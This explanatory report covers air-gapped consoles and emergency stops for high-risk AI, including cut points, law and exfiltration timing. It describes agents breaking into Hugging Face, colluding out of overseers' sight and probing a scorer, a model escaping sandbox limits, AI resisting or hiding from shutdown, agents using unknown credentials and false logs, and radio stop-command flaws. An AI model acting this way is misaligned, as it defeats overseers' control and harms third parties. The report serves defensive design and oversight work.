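# Air-gapped operator consoles and network-reachable emergency stops for high-risk AI systems

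## What an emergency stop, an operator console and an air gap are

An emergency stop is a control that lets a person bring a system to a safe state immediately, whatever the system is doing. The operator console is where that person watches the system and can stop it; it may be a desk full of screens or a single red button on a wall. Factories and power stations have long had both. Organisations that run powerful AI systems now need them too, and must choose how the stop command travels. If it travels over a network, an operator can send it from almost anywhere, but other parties may be able to reach the equipment that carries it. Alternatively, the console can have an air gap, meaning no wired or wireless data connection to the AI system, and send the stop command over dedicated wiring.

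### The emergency stop in industry

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops on machines, defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce hazards to people, machinery or work in progress. ANSI, the US standards body, lists palm buttons, wires, ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals as ways to trigger it. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not impair other protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It stays in effect until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

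ISO also requires the emergency stop to be designed so that a person can decide to press it without first thinking through the consequences. This is much harder to achieve for a service on which thousands of customers depend than for a lathe, because an operator who knows that a stop would interrupt the service will hesitate. Under the standard, an emergency stop may complement guards and other safeguards but never replace them, and machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk are exempt.

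In a nuclear power station, the counterpart to an emergency stop is the scram, a rapid shutdown that operators can trigger by hand. In a common reactor design, the manual switch cuts the current that holds the control rods above the core. The rods then drop under their own weight, regardless of the state of the reaction, and absorb the neutrons that keep it going.

In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) group stop buttons and scram rods with dead-man's controls, which halt a machine when the operator lets go. They observe that in all of these, the ability to halt a process belongs to its surroundings and not to the process itself. Their own experiments show that an AI stop can easily lack this property. They planted halting messages in web pages that AI agents visited while carrying out harmful tasks, and recorded whether the agents stopped. They put the message in the second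 page of every run, so delivery was certain, but halting was still a matter of probability and varied strongly with the underlying model. All four kinds of message they tried also halted agents doing legitimate work. Such a message comes from outside the agent, but the agent's own processing determines whether it has any effect.

Researchers who survey AI safety use "off-switch" for much the same thing as an emergency stop. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement of research priorities, defines it as a mechanism that allows the effective shutdown of a system. It notes that shutdown can be hard because an AI system may be spread over many machines, and because a critical task such as driving has to pass to another system when the first one stops. Industrial machines have versions of both problems; ISO notes, for instance, that magnetic chucks and brakes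 may have to keep working after a stop. But Song and colleagues add that an AI system might itself act to prevent people from shutting it down, which industrial machines do not do. This possibility makes the route of the stop command especially important.

### The four parts of a stop path

The stop path runs from the operator's action to its effect and consists of the button, the wiring or link, any logic in between, and the device that carries out the stop. ISO divides the same equipment into input, processing and output elements. A machine standard can begin at the button because a worker at a lathe can see the danger, such as a sleeve catching in the chuck. The operator of an AI system seldom sees the danger directly and depends on readings that a computer has prepared. The stop path for an AI system must therefore also include what comes before the button, which gives it four parts.

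| Part | What it is | Networked form | Isolated form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | What tells the operator that something is wrong | A dashboard that the AI system's own servers feed | A separate instrument, or a feed that runs one way only |
| Decision | The judgement that the system must stop | Engineers who confer over the company's chat service | A person at the console with authority to act alone |
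| Command | The signal from the button to the cutting device | A message to a management server | Current in a dedicated pair of wires |
| Cut | The device that takes away something the system needs | A breaker that accepts instructions over the network | A breaker that responds only to its own wires |

A site can network or isolate each part separately, so the phrase "air-gapped stop" is ambiguous. A button on private wires gives much less protection if the breaker it controls also accepts instructions from the building's management network, because an intruder could close the breaker again. Even a perfectly isolated command doesn't help an operator whose only dashboard wrongly shows that all is well. The cut can be made at several cut points: the power supply, the network link, the credentials the AI system uses to log in elsewhere, the service that runs the model, or the motor or valve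 of a machine.

Song and colleagues cite Ashby's law, a principle of cybernetics which says that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls to guarantee safety. An emergency stop can be a single switch because it only ends the system's operation and does not steer it. Deciding when to use it is still complex, because someone needs enough information to recognise, among all the things a capable model might do, the behaviour that calls for a stop.

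### What counts as an air gap

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that are not physically connected, where data moves only by hand, under human control. In the glossary's example, a person carries a disk from one computer to another on the opposite side of a room.

Taken literally, the wording does not cover wireless connections. Members of the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers set common rules, discussed this omission in 2022. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes Ben Wilson's proposal to insert "or wirelessly". TechTarget's dictionary entry, *air gap (air gapping)*, already includes the inability to connect wirelessly in its definition. Only this stricter definition is useful for a stop console, because one forgotten Wi-Fi card would break the air gap.

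The air gap separates the console, its wires and the breaker from the AI system and its network. The wire from the console to the breaker looks like the kind of physical connection that Shirey's definition rules out, but it lies entirely on one side of the gap. Although the breaker carries the AI system's power, the two exchange no data.

People often use the same terms for weaker arrangements, such as firewalls. A firewall is a device or program that controls which connections pass between parts of a network. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial equipment that firewalls are very flexible and typically form the main protection for such equipment. It also stresses that they protect only when properly configured, and reports that sites vary considerably in how they handle outbound traffic. Because a firewall joins two networks and passes whatever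 its rules permit, one mistaken rule can make a console reachable without any visible change at the console.

A virtual network uses the same cables and switches as ordinary traffic, and only configuration separates the two. An out-of-band path is a management connection kept separate from the network that carries normal traffic, so that administrators can still control the equipment when that network has problems. The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) uses the term for both virtual and physical separation. It describes virtual separation as cheaper but less secure, because devices on the ordinary network may capture management traffic and an intruder can use a shared login server to move from one network to the other.

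The out-of-band management design that the NSA considers most secure has its own cabling and servers and a dedicated port on every device. It is still a network, and every managed device connects to both it and the operational network. Separate cabling alone does not prevent a compromised device from reaching others over the management network, so the NSA suggests special console switches for critical devices. If an AI system took control of its own server, that server could be the compromised device, so a stop that relies on an out-of-band path may still be a network-reachable stop.

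NIST mentions a hardware alternative to the firewall, the one-way link (or data diode), which lets data pass in only one direction.

### Three grades of isolated console

Isolated consoles differ mainly in how much computing they contain. The simplest is a *plain contact*, a switch with its own wires running straight to the cut point. It has no software or network address, so it cannot receive messages. It also gives the operator no information, so the operator needs another source to know when to press it.

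A *receive-only console* adds a computer that displays readings from the AI system, received through a one-way link. The computer cannot issue the stop command, and the button beside the screen still has its own contact and wires. By Shirey's wording, this console no longer has a full air gap, because data crosses without anyone carrying it. In NIST's example, the diode protects a plant's controllers, which send data, from trouble among the business computers that receive it. A stop console is on the receiving end, so an intruder in the AI system cannot get a reply from it but can still influence what appears on its screen.

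The *command console* is a computer that also issues the stop command, over links it shares with no other network. It can do things a bare switch cannot, such as shutting down servers in a set order, withdrawing credentials, or stopping one group of machines while the rest keep running. But the stop then depends on software, and on the condition of every update and storage device anyone has brought to that computer.

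### Which AI systems are high-risk

The phrase "high-risk AI system" has a legal sense and a looser one. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies the label based on how AI is used, regardless of the model's size or ability. The label covers AI in certain regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, and AI in a list of fields that includes hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The infrastructure category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The label brings legal duties, including human oversight.

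In the looser sense, the phrase refers to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, when companies run them as agents. Song and colleagues use "agent" to mean a system that plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. It may create files, use the web or delegate work to other agents. The Act covers general-purpose models under separate rules, so a frontier agent can be dangerous without being "high-risk" in the Act's terms. A small model that regulates a pump may meet the legal definition even if it cannot plan.

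The route of the stop command became a pressing matter in 2026, when AI agents under test reached outside systems. In July, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August report by the evaluation group METR. Lee and colleagues also mention that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, got around the network restrictions of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in a small fraction of training episodes. Operators therefore have to consider whether an agent that can break into another company's servers could also reach the equipment that carries their stop command.

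### A data hall and a waterworks

This report uses two invented sites as examples. The first is a data hall, a large room of servers that runs a single frontier model. Customers use the model as an agent that writes and runs code and connects to the internet. If grid power fails, batteries take over, followed by diesel generators. Disconnecting the site from the grid therefore doesn't stop the model until the end of the ride-through, the time the site can run on its own reserves. Engineers manage the servers over an out-of-band path, and operators staff a control room in the building day and night.

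The other site is a waterworks that supplies a town. An AI controller reads the flow and quality of the water and sets how much chlorine and other chemicals the dosing pumps add. An operator is on site during the day, and at night the nearest one is on call at home. The controller is much simpler than a frontier model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries, places predictive models like this one close to the pumps and sensors, and large language models typically in the business networks above them.

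The waterworks' controller can do harm without planning anything. CISA warns that a model can lose accuracy as conditions diverge from its training data, and that attackers can manipulate models into bypassing safety measures. It distinguishes "safety", which concerns physical harm, from "security", which concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. At the waterworks, a security failure can quickly become a safety failure, since a false sensor reading may lead to a wrong dose in the town's water.

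Cutting the power would not be safe there either, because the dosing pumps would stop while the water kept flowing, and the town would receive water without disinfectant. The safe state is more likely to be a fixed dose under manual control. This requires staff who can still run the plant by hand, and CISA lists the loss of this skill among the risks of relying on AI. Such plants normally have connections to the outside. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, explains how to make these connections safely, and its eighth principle is to establish an isolation plan.

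The agent in the data hall might look for its own stop path, and an outsider might use the waterworks controller as a way in. The same argument for an isolated console applies at both sites. If the AI system cannot reach the command path by cable or radio, nobody can attack that path through the AI system's network. This argument covers only the command, and the other three parts of the stop path rely on their own protections.

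## What the stop must cut, how fast, and what the law requires

A company that wants an isolated stop command still has to specify in writing what the stop will cut and how quickly it must act. The law only partly settles these questions. By December 2026, legislators in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento had all addressed the ability to shut down an AI system, but their rules and proposals mostly require that ability and let the company choose how the command reaches the system.

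### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that puts it on the market) to let the people who oversee it interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This duty, in paragraph 4(e), applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It requires the ability to stop the system but no particular mechanism, so a menu item on a web dashboard could count as a similar procedure. Article 15 adds that high-risk systems must resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter how they work. A regulator could argue that a stop an intruder can easily block does not meet this requirement, but the article does not prescribe separate wiring.

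Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields of use and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The waterworks has until December 2027 if its controller counts as a safety component in the supply of water. Article 14 does not cover the data hall's general-purpose model by itself. A customer who builds a recruitment tool on the model takes on the duty, but can meet it by switching off the tool while the model keeps running.

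The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from 20 January 2027, goes further on how a stop must behave under attack. Manufacturers must design control systems that withstand foreseeable malicious interference and emergency stops that are always available, as the ISO standard also requires. After a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. If the machine uses wireless control, a lost or faulty connection must not create a hazard. These rules specify results, so manufacturers may choose how to prove that an intruder on the network cannot block the stop, though separate wiring is probably the easiest way. The regulation applies to machines with moving parts, such as dosing pumps, and exempts ordinary IT equipment, so it has little bearing on the data hall's servers.

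The nearest thing the United States has to an emergency-stop rule for computer rooms is PE-10, a control in NIST's security catalogue SP 800-53 that predates the present debate. It requires an organisation to be able to shut off power to the systems it names, place the switches where authorised staff can reach them, and protect the switches from unauthorised use. Federal agencies apply PE-10 to systems whose failure would have a moderate or high impact, and other organisations may adopt it voluntarily. It covers only power, and it allows a breaker that a management server can also control. The next control, PE-11, requires an uninterruptible power supply. If the PE-10 switch is between the grid and that supply's batteries, the servers will keep running after someone presses it.

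The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the American proposals. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, with support from both parties. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies would have to maintain "a technical capability" to stop inference (running a model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down.

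Lieu's text, dated 13 July, contains nothing about how the command reaches the servers. This gap is strange because the text's list of "covered incidents" includes an AI system's interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and its concealment from a shutdown mechanism. A company would have to report such an incident within 15 days, but no clause would require it to build a stop that the AI system cannot reach.

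Other clauses would still affect the design. After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act. The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable", with no figure given in seconds, preserve its telemetry and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify compliance by audit, telemetry or inspection. The company could petition against the order within 48 hours, but the petition would not suspend it, and defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. To meet these terms, a stop needs a reading that proves the cut took effect, and it must work without destroying evidence. A sudden power cut leaves the weights on disk but wipes any logs held in the servers' working memory, so the site should continuously copy its logs to storage that the stop leaves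 powered.

H.R. 9917 covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering them to others. The data hall might qualify, but the waterworks falls far below both thresholds. In a press article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, Lieu says the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The definition of a covered incident also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which may leave out cases like the July attack on Hugging Face. DW pointed out at the time that the proposed mechanism would not stop a product still in testing. On 20 September, the Indian Express (2026) described the bill as stalled. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

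Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is simpler. According to A News, Kennedy says it would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, which the company, not the government, would activate. His description does not specify how the stop signal must reach the model. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September. Senator Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, and that an open-ended mandate might cover search engines and software for prescribing drugs. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. In mid-November, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) still listed the House and Senate bills as proposals in *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center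 for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

California has come closest to setting a requirement for the path. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. The order does not itself require a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* makes clear. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists among the topics a kill switch for frontier models and says an independent organisation would verify the switch's effectiveness on an ongoing basis. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

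The resulting report recommends that developers of large AI systems show that they can shut models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. State officials could also order a halt. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order would take effect immediately, before any court review.

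In the podcast transcript *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin summarises a recommendation for kill switches that companies' own AIs cannot compromise. If the legislature adopts that standard, a networked stop will be hard to defend, because the company would have to show that its model cannot take over any server, account or switch that the command passes through. This would be easier to show for a dedicated pair of wires.

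None of this is law yet. On 1 December Newsom announced another order to speed up agencies' preparations for AI bills that four lawmakers had drafted (CalMatters, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Legislative expert Chris Micheli expects lawmakers to take up AI in January, because the new legislature meets only briefly on 7 December before recessing until 4 January (KALW, *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026).

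| Rule or proposal | What it demands | Separate path? | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A stop button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state | No | Law; duty starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | An emergency stop that always works; controls that withstand foreseeable attack | Not by name, though it may be the easiest proof | Law; due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
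| NIST PE-10 | Power shutoff, switches within reach, protection against misuse | No | Current; for federal systems of moderate or high impact |
| H.R. 9917 | Capability to stop inference, end access, suspend accounts and shut down | No | Introduced in the House; not passed |
| AI Emergency Button Act | A kill switch in advanced models | Not in Kennedy's description | Blocked in the Senate; introduced in the House |
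| California order of 18 September | Recommendations on a verified kill switch | Not in the order; by Wiblin's account, the report seeks a switch that the AI cannot compromise | Report delivered; no statute |

Even a basic ability to stop an AI system would be new to many organisations. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

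### Where to cut

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by level, from the chips and buildings an AI system needs to the software and communications it acts through. Each level has an owner with technical control over it, who may not be the model's developer. Each level also allows both narrow and broad actions. For example, a network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can switch off one chip or the whole building.

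Anyone who issues a shutdown order, they write, has to work out where the incident comes from, which mechanism will halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. An emergency stop is valuable largely because the site answers these questions in advance, so the operator only has to decide whether to press it.

The five cut points differ in reach, speed and collateral damage. The speeds below are rough engineering estimates for a site that has prepared the cut.

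| Cut point | Reach | Speed | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Everything on the circuits that lose power | At once below the batteries; after the ride-through above them | All customers lose service; unsaved data disappear; restart is slow |
| Network link | All contact with the outside, including theft of weights; the model still runs inside | Seconds, if the site knows every link | All customers and remote staff lose access; data survive |
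| Credentials | Only the accounts that staff know about | Seconds to hours, because open sessions may outlast the revocation | Limited to the services behind those accounts |
| Model service | Every agent that relies on this service, wherever its other software runs | Seconds, if the servers obey | All users of the model; other work in the building continues |
| Actuator | One machine or process | Usually under a second | The process loses automatic control |

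Cutting the model service stalls an agent even if its program runs on a customer's laptop or a rented server abroad, because the program needs an answer from the model at every step. Ordinary software that the agent has already installed on other people's machines keeps running. The cut could fail if the AI system has taken over the model's servers, because the stop command usually goes to software on those servers. Revoking credentials has a different weakness, since staff can revoke only the credentials they know about.

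Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, note signs from testing that agents have acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators. They arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control system as a ladder with six rungs, each with its own way of failing:

1. The developer or deployer detects the problem. The system may conceal its activity, or nobody may be watching closely enough.
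2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the network or revokes credentials. The agent may hold credentials that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running on machines that the developer does not control.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time.
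5. Network companies disconnect the site under compulsion. The authorities would have to reach many private firms, and one missed path is a problem.
6. A utility or grid operator cuts the electricity. Backup power may keep the site running, or the agent may use computers outside US jurisdiction.

Colgan and colleagues examine what American authorities could do from outside, and conclude that officials could not lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough. Operators at a stop console inside the building are better placed, because the staff of a company that runs its own model in its own data hall can carry out rungs two, three and four themselves. The paper also warns that the failures are not independent, because a capable system could simultaneously deceive the people who would order a shutdown, compromise the IT that would execute it and falsify the monitoring. An isolated command path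 protects only against the compromised IT.

#### Copies elsewhere and backup power

Many specialists doubt that a local stop would achieve much. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI already runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". The Indian Express argues that there is no single plug to pull because AI systems run in many data centres around the world, which have their own backup systems. Colgan and colleagues describe two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They add that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could train one. They concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent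 can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

Backup power is a serious obstacle for a government that can cut off only the grid supply. The site's own engineers can avoid the problem by placing the breaker between the batteries and the servers, so that opening it stops both the batteries and the generators from keeping the model running.

Copies are the harder problem, and how hard depends on where the system is running. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider a shutdown technically relatively straightforward while an AI system is confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down at all once it has spread widely across personal computers.

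Colgan and colleagues likewise see the strongest case for cutting power when a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed frontier model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and feeds the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, but the hardware has a known address.

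A local stop is worth having as long as the system is confined to known hardware, and one of the stop's main purposes is to keep the system there. A stolen copy of a frontier model could not run on an ordinary personal computer, because a terabyte of weights would not fit in its memory, but it could run on many rented servers.

The sensible choice for the data hall is to cut both the outside network links and the power downstream of the batteries. Cutting the links stops theft and attacks on others within seconds and preserves the evidence, but the model keeps running and may find a forgotten link, a possibility that cutting the power removes. A single button can drop the links at once and the power a few seconds later, after the logs have reached safe storage. Machine builders call this a category 1 stop, in which the power stays on just long enough to bring the machine to a controlled halt.

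Shutting down the model cuts off every customer at once. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that workflows could break down overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most because they tend to depend on one model. H.R. 9917 would have regulators consider a move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Customers with critical operations need such a fallback ready before a shutdown, and an operator who knows they have one will hesitate less to stop the model.

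#### Why the waterworks cannot simply switch off

At the waterworks, the stop must cut at the actuator and leave the chlorine pump running. The chlorine concentration is the amount added per hour divided by the hourly flow of water. If 100 cubic metres of water pass through the plant each hour and the target is 1 milligram of chlorine per litre (1 gram per cubic metre), the pump must add 100 grams an hour.

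Switching the pump off would bring the concentration down to zero. Holding the pump at its last setting could be worse, because that setting may be the reason for the stop. If a faulty or hijacked controller had raised the dose tenfold, the stop would keep the concentration at 10 milligrams per litre, twice the World Health Organization's guideline value of 5.

A fixed rate that staff have chosen beforehand avoids both outcomes. At 100 grams an hour, the concentration rises to 2 milligrams per litre if the flow halves at night and falls to 0.5 if the flow doubles in the morning. Both levels are tolerable, though not ideal, for the hours that staff need to take over by hand. The emergency stop must therefore switch control of the pump's rate from the AI controller to a manual dial, over wiring that the controller cannot influence.

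Other chemicals may need a different safe state. A fluoride pump, for example, can stop, because an overdose can harm people and a few days without added fluoride will not. The specification should list a safe state for each pump.

### How much time there is

Whether copies defeat the data hall's stop depends on whether the cut comes before the weights have left. It comes in time if

time to detect + time to decide + time to cut < size of the weights ÷ outbound speed.

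All figures here are assumptions. The weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Monitoring takes 60 seconds to show that a copy is leaving, and the operator takes another 120 seconds to decide. Cutting the network, or the power between the batteries and the equipment, takes effect immediately. If the power is cut before it reaches the batteries, they keep the system running for another 10 minutes, including its network equipment.

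| Outbound speed | Time for a full copy | Share gone after 180 s (immediate cut) | Share gone after 780 s (cut above the batteries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 s | All | All |
| 10 Gbit/s | 800 s | 22.5% | 97.5% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 8,000 s (2 h 13 min) | 2.25% | 9.75% |

At 100 Gbit/s the full copy leaves in 80 seconds, which is 100 seconds before the operator presses the button. Detection alone takes 60 seconds, so improving the button or its wiring would not help. The site would need either a slower link or an automatic cut that trips on unusual outbound traffic, with the emergency stop as a backup. If the cut is immediate, a person can act in time at speeds below about 44 Gbit/s. If the cut is upstream of the batteries, the limit falls to about 10 Gbit/s.

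Capping the outbound speed does little to limit a service that mostly sends text. At 1 Gbit/s, the hall can send 125 million bytes a second. A token, the word fragment in which language models produce text, averages about four bytes. Even if packaging multiplies the traffic by fifty, the hall can send roughly 600,000 tokens a second. Agents that move large files for customers would reach the cap sooner.

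The result is sensitive to the assumptions. A thief could often compress the weights to a quarter of their size with modest loss of quality, and the full copy would then leave in 20 seconds at the high speed and 2,000 at the low one. Sixty seconds is also optimistic for detecting a slow theft, because a trickle of data hidden among customers' downloads is less conspicuous than a sudden flood at 100 Gbit/s and may go unnoticed for hours. The cap helps only if a monitor can detect the theft in the extra time it provides. The 10-minute ride-through covers only the batteries, and the diesel generators would extend it until their fuel ran out.

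The 120 seconds allowed for a decision deserve the most suspicion. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s 2013 order against Knight Capital, the large stockbroker took 45 minutes to stop a runaway trading system on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers, and an old, defective function on that server started running again. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

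Before trading began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them because Knight did not treat such messages as alerts. Staff then tried to repair the system while it was trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers faulty too. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedures to guide its staff when a significant problem arose.

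Knight's software did not resist its operators. They spent the time on diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis made things worse. A 1 Gbit/s link would carry about a third of the data hall's weights out in 45 minutes. An emergency stop saves that time only if the site's rules allow the operator to press it before diagnosing the problem.

In the Hugging Face incident, recognising the problem took days. The agents attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, also from August, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

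OpenAI thus made the connection nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. The attack ended on 13 July, but not because an operator had recognised the agents as the attackers and pressed a stop. To illustrate what such a delay allows, a terabyte could leave in nine days on a line of about 10 Mbit/s, which is slower than many home connections. METR judged, however, that this attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A faster or better isolated button would not have shortened the delay, because nobody at OpenAI yet had a reason to press it.

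The waterworks also has a time limit, set by the tank where chlorine acts on the water before it flows to the town. If the tank holds 50 cubic metres and 100 pass through each hour, the water spends about half an hour there. An operator on site who notices a wrong dose can reach the button within minutes, while the affected water is still in the tank. At night, an operator who lives 40 minutes away arrives after some of the affected water has left the tank.

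The site can remove part of this problem by choosing a small pump. A pump that delivers at most 200 grams of chlorine an hour cannot raise the dose above 4 milligrams per litre, even at the lowest flow of 50 cubic metres an hour. But a small pump does not help if the controller sets the dose to zero. For that case the plant needs either an automatic device that restores the fixed dose when the chlorine level is low, or a stop that the operator can trigger from home.

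## How stops that can be reached over a network fail

A stop command that travels by radio or over a shared network can fail in three ways. A fault or an impostor can stop a system that was running safely (a false trip). A genuine command from the operator can have no effect (a blocked stop). An outage can cut the path, leaving the operator no way to send the command. Most documented cases come from outside AI, in railways, construction sites, a petrochemical plant and telephone networks, where engineers have had years to investigate what went wrong.

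### False trips

#### Polish trains

Polish trains have a radio-stop function. A driver or dispatcher who sees danger sends a signal over the railway's radio channel, and every train within range brakes. The signal doesn't identify its sender, because the designers relied on outsiders staying off that channel. Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* cites a Wired report that the signal is quite easy to imitate.

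On 25 August 2023, someone sent a false stop signal near Szczecin, in north-west Poland. More than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to the transport news portal CFTS. False signals also stopped trains between Warsaw and Białystok on 27 August. Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland* (2023) reports that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the weekend. On 29 August, 25 passenger trains stopped in four regions, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. Brussels Signal (2023) reported that after some trains had stopped, the intruders played the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin over the radio. Police detained two men, one of them a serving police officer.

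The rail operator said that passengers were never in danger. A train is usually safe when it is standing still, so the result was hours of delay. According to Radio Gdańsk, some analysts objected to the term "cyber-attack" because the senders had only used the railway's own frequencies. Nobody had to break into anything to stop a train, which shows how weak the protection was. Wired reported at the time that Poland planned to move its railways almost entirely to digital mobile radio, which authenticates its users, by 2025.

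However, because the signal is open, a driver who sees a blocked track can stop every train nearby without logging in or knowing who operates them.

#### American freight trains

A more complicated device on freight trains in the United States has a similar weakness. A unit on the last car sends data to the locomotive by radio, and in an emergency the driver can use the same link to apply the brakes from the rear. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) describes a flaw in this link, CVE-2025-1727, that affects every version of the protocol. Each message includes a checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents, which lets the receiver detect transmission errors but not verify who sent the message.

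An attacker within radio range could use the flaw to send brake commands to the train's rear unit. CISA warns that this could stop the train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. The agency rated the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 7.2 on a newer one. It knew of no attack that had used the flaw, and noted that nobody could exploit it over the internet.

The rail industry had known about the problem for 20 years, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. Siemens, one of three manufacturers that CISA lists as affected, says it plans no software fix because the flaw is in the protocol, not its products. The Association of American Railroads is working on replacement equipment and protocols, but CISA's advisory, last revised on 18 September 2025, gives no date for the replacement. A manufacturer cannot easily change the protocol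 alone, because the units at the two ends of a train must use the same one and may come from different companies.

#### Cranes and other industrial machines

Many cranes have a radio remote with an emergency stop button. Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*, examined documents from 17 vendors and products from seven of them. Security Affairs' *Cranes, drills and other industrial machines exposed to hack by RF protocols* names the seven as Saga, Juuko, Telecrane, Hetronic, Circuit Design, Autec and Elca. The researchers, who worked for the security company Trend Micro, also drove around an area with a 10-kilometre radius and found more than a dozen construction sites that used such remotes, eight of which let them run tests.

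All seven remotes the researchers tested were vulnerable to replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again later. None of the vendors gave the stop command any special protection, so an attacker could keep a crane out of use by repeating it. In every case, the researchers also managed to switch the machine on again after the operator had pressed the emergency stop.

The receivers kept the stop in effect until a reset, as the ISO standard requires, but they could not distinguish the operator's reset from a stranger's. The weakness was entirely in the command, and the two safety relays that interrupted the power were sound.

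Most car keys and garage door openers already resisted replay by using a rolling code, which changes with every press. Andersson and colleagues explain that vendors designed the industrial protocols decades ago, when equipment for attacking radio links was expensive, and intended the safety features to prevent accidents. Some remotes send a regular signal to show the operator is still within range. This resembles a heartbeat stop, which acts when a regular permission signal stops arriving. The researchers could forge the signal that Juuko's remotes send, so receiving it did not prove that the operator was there.

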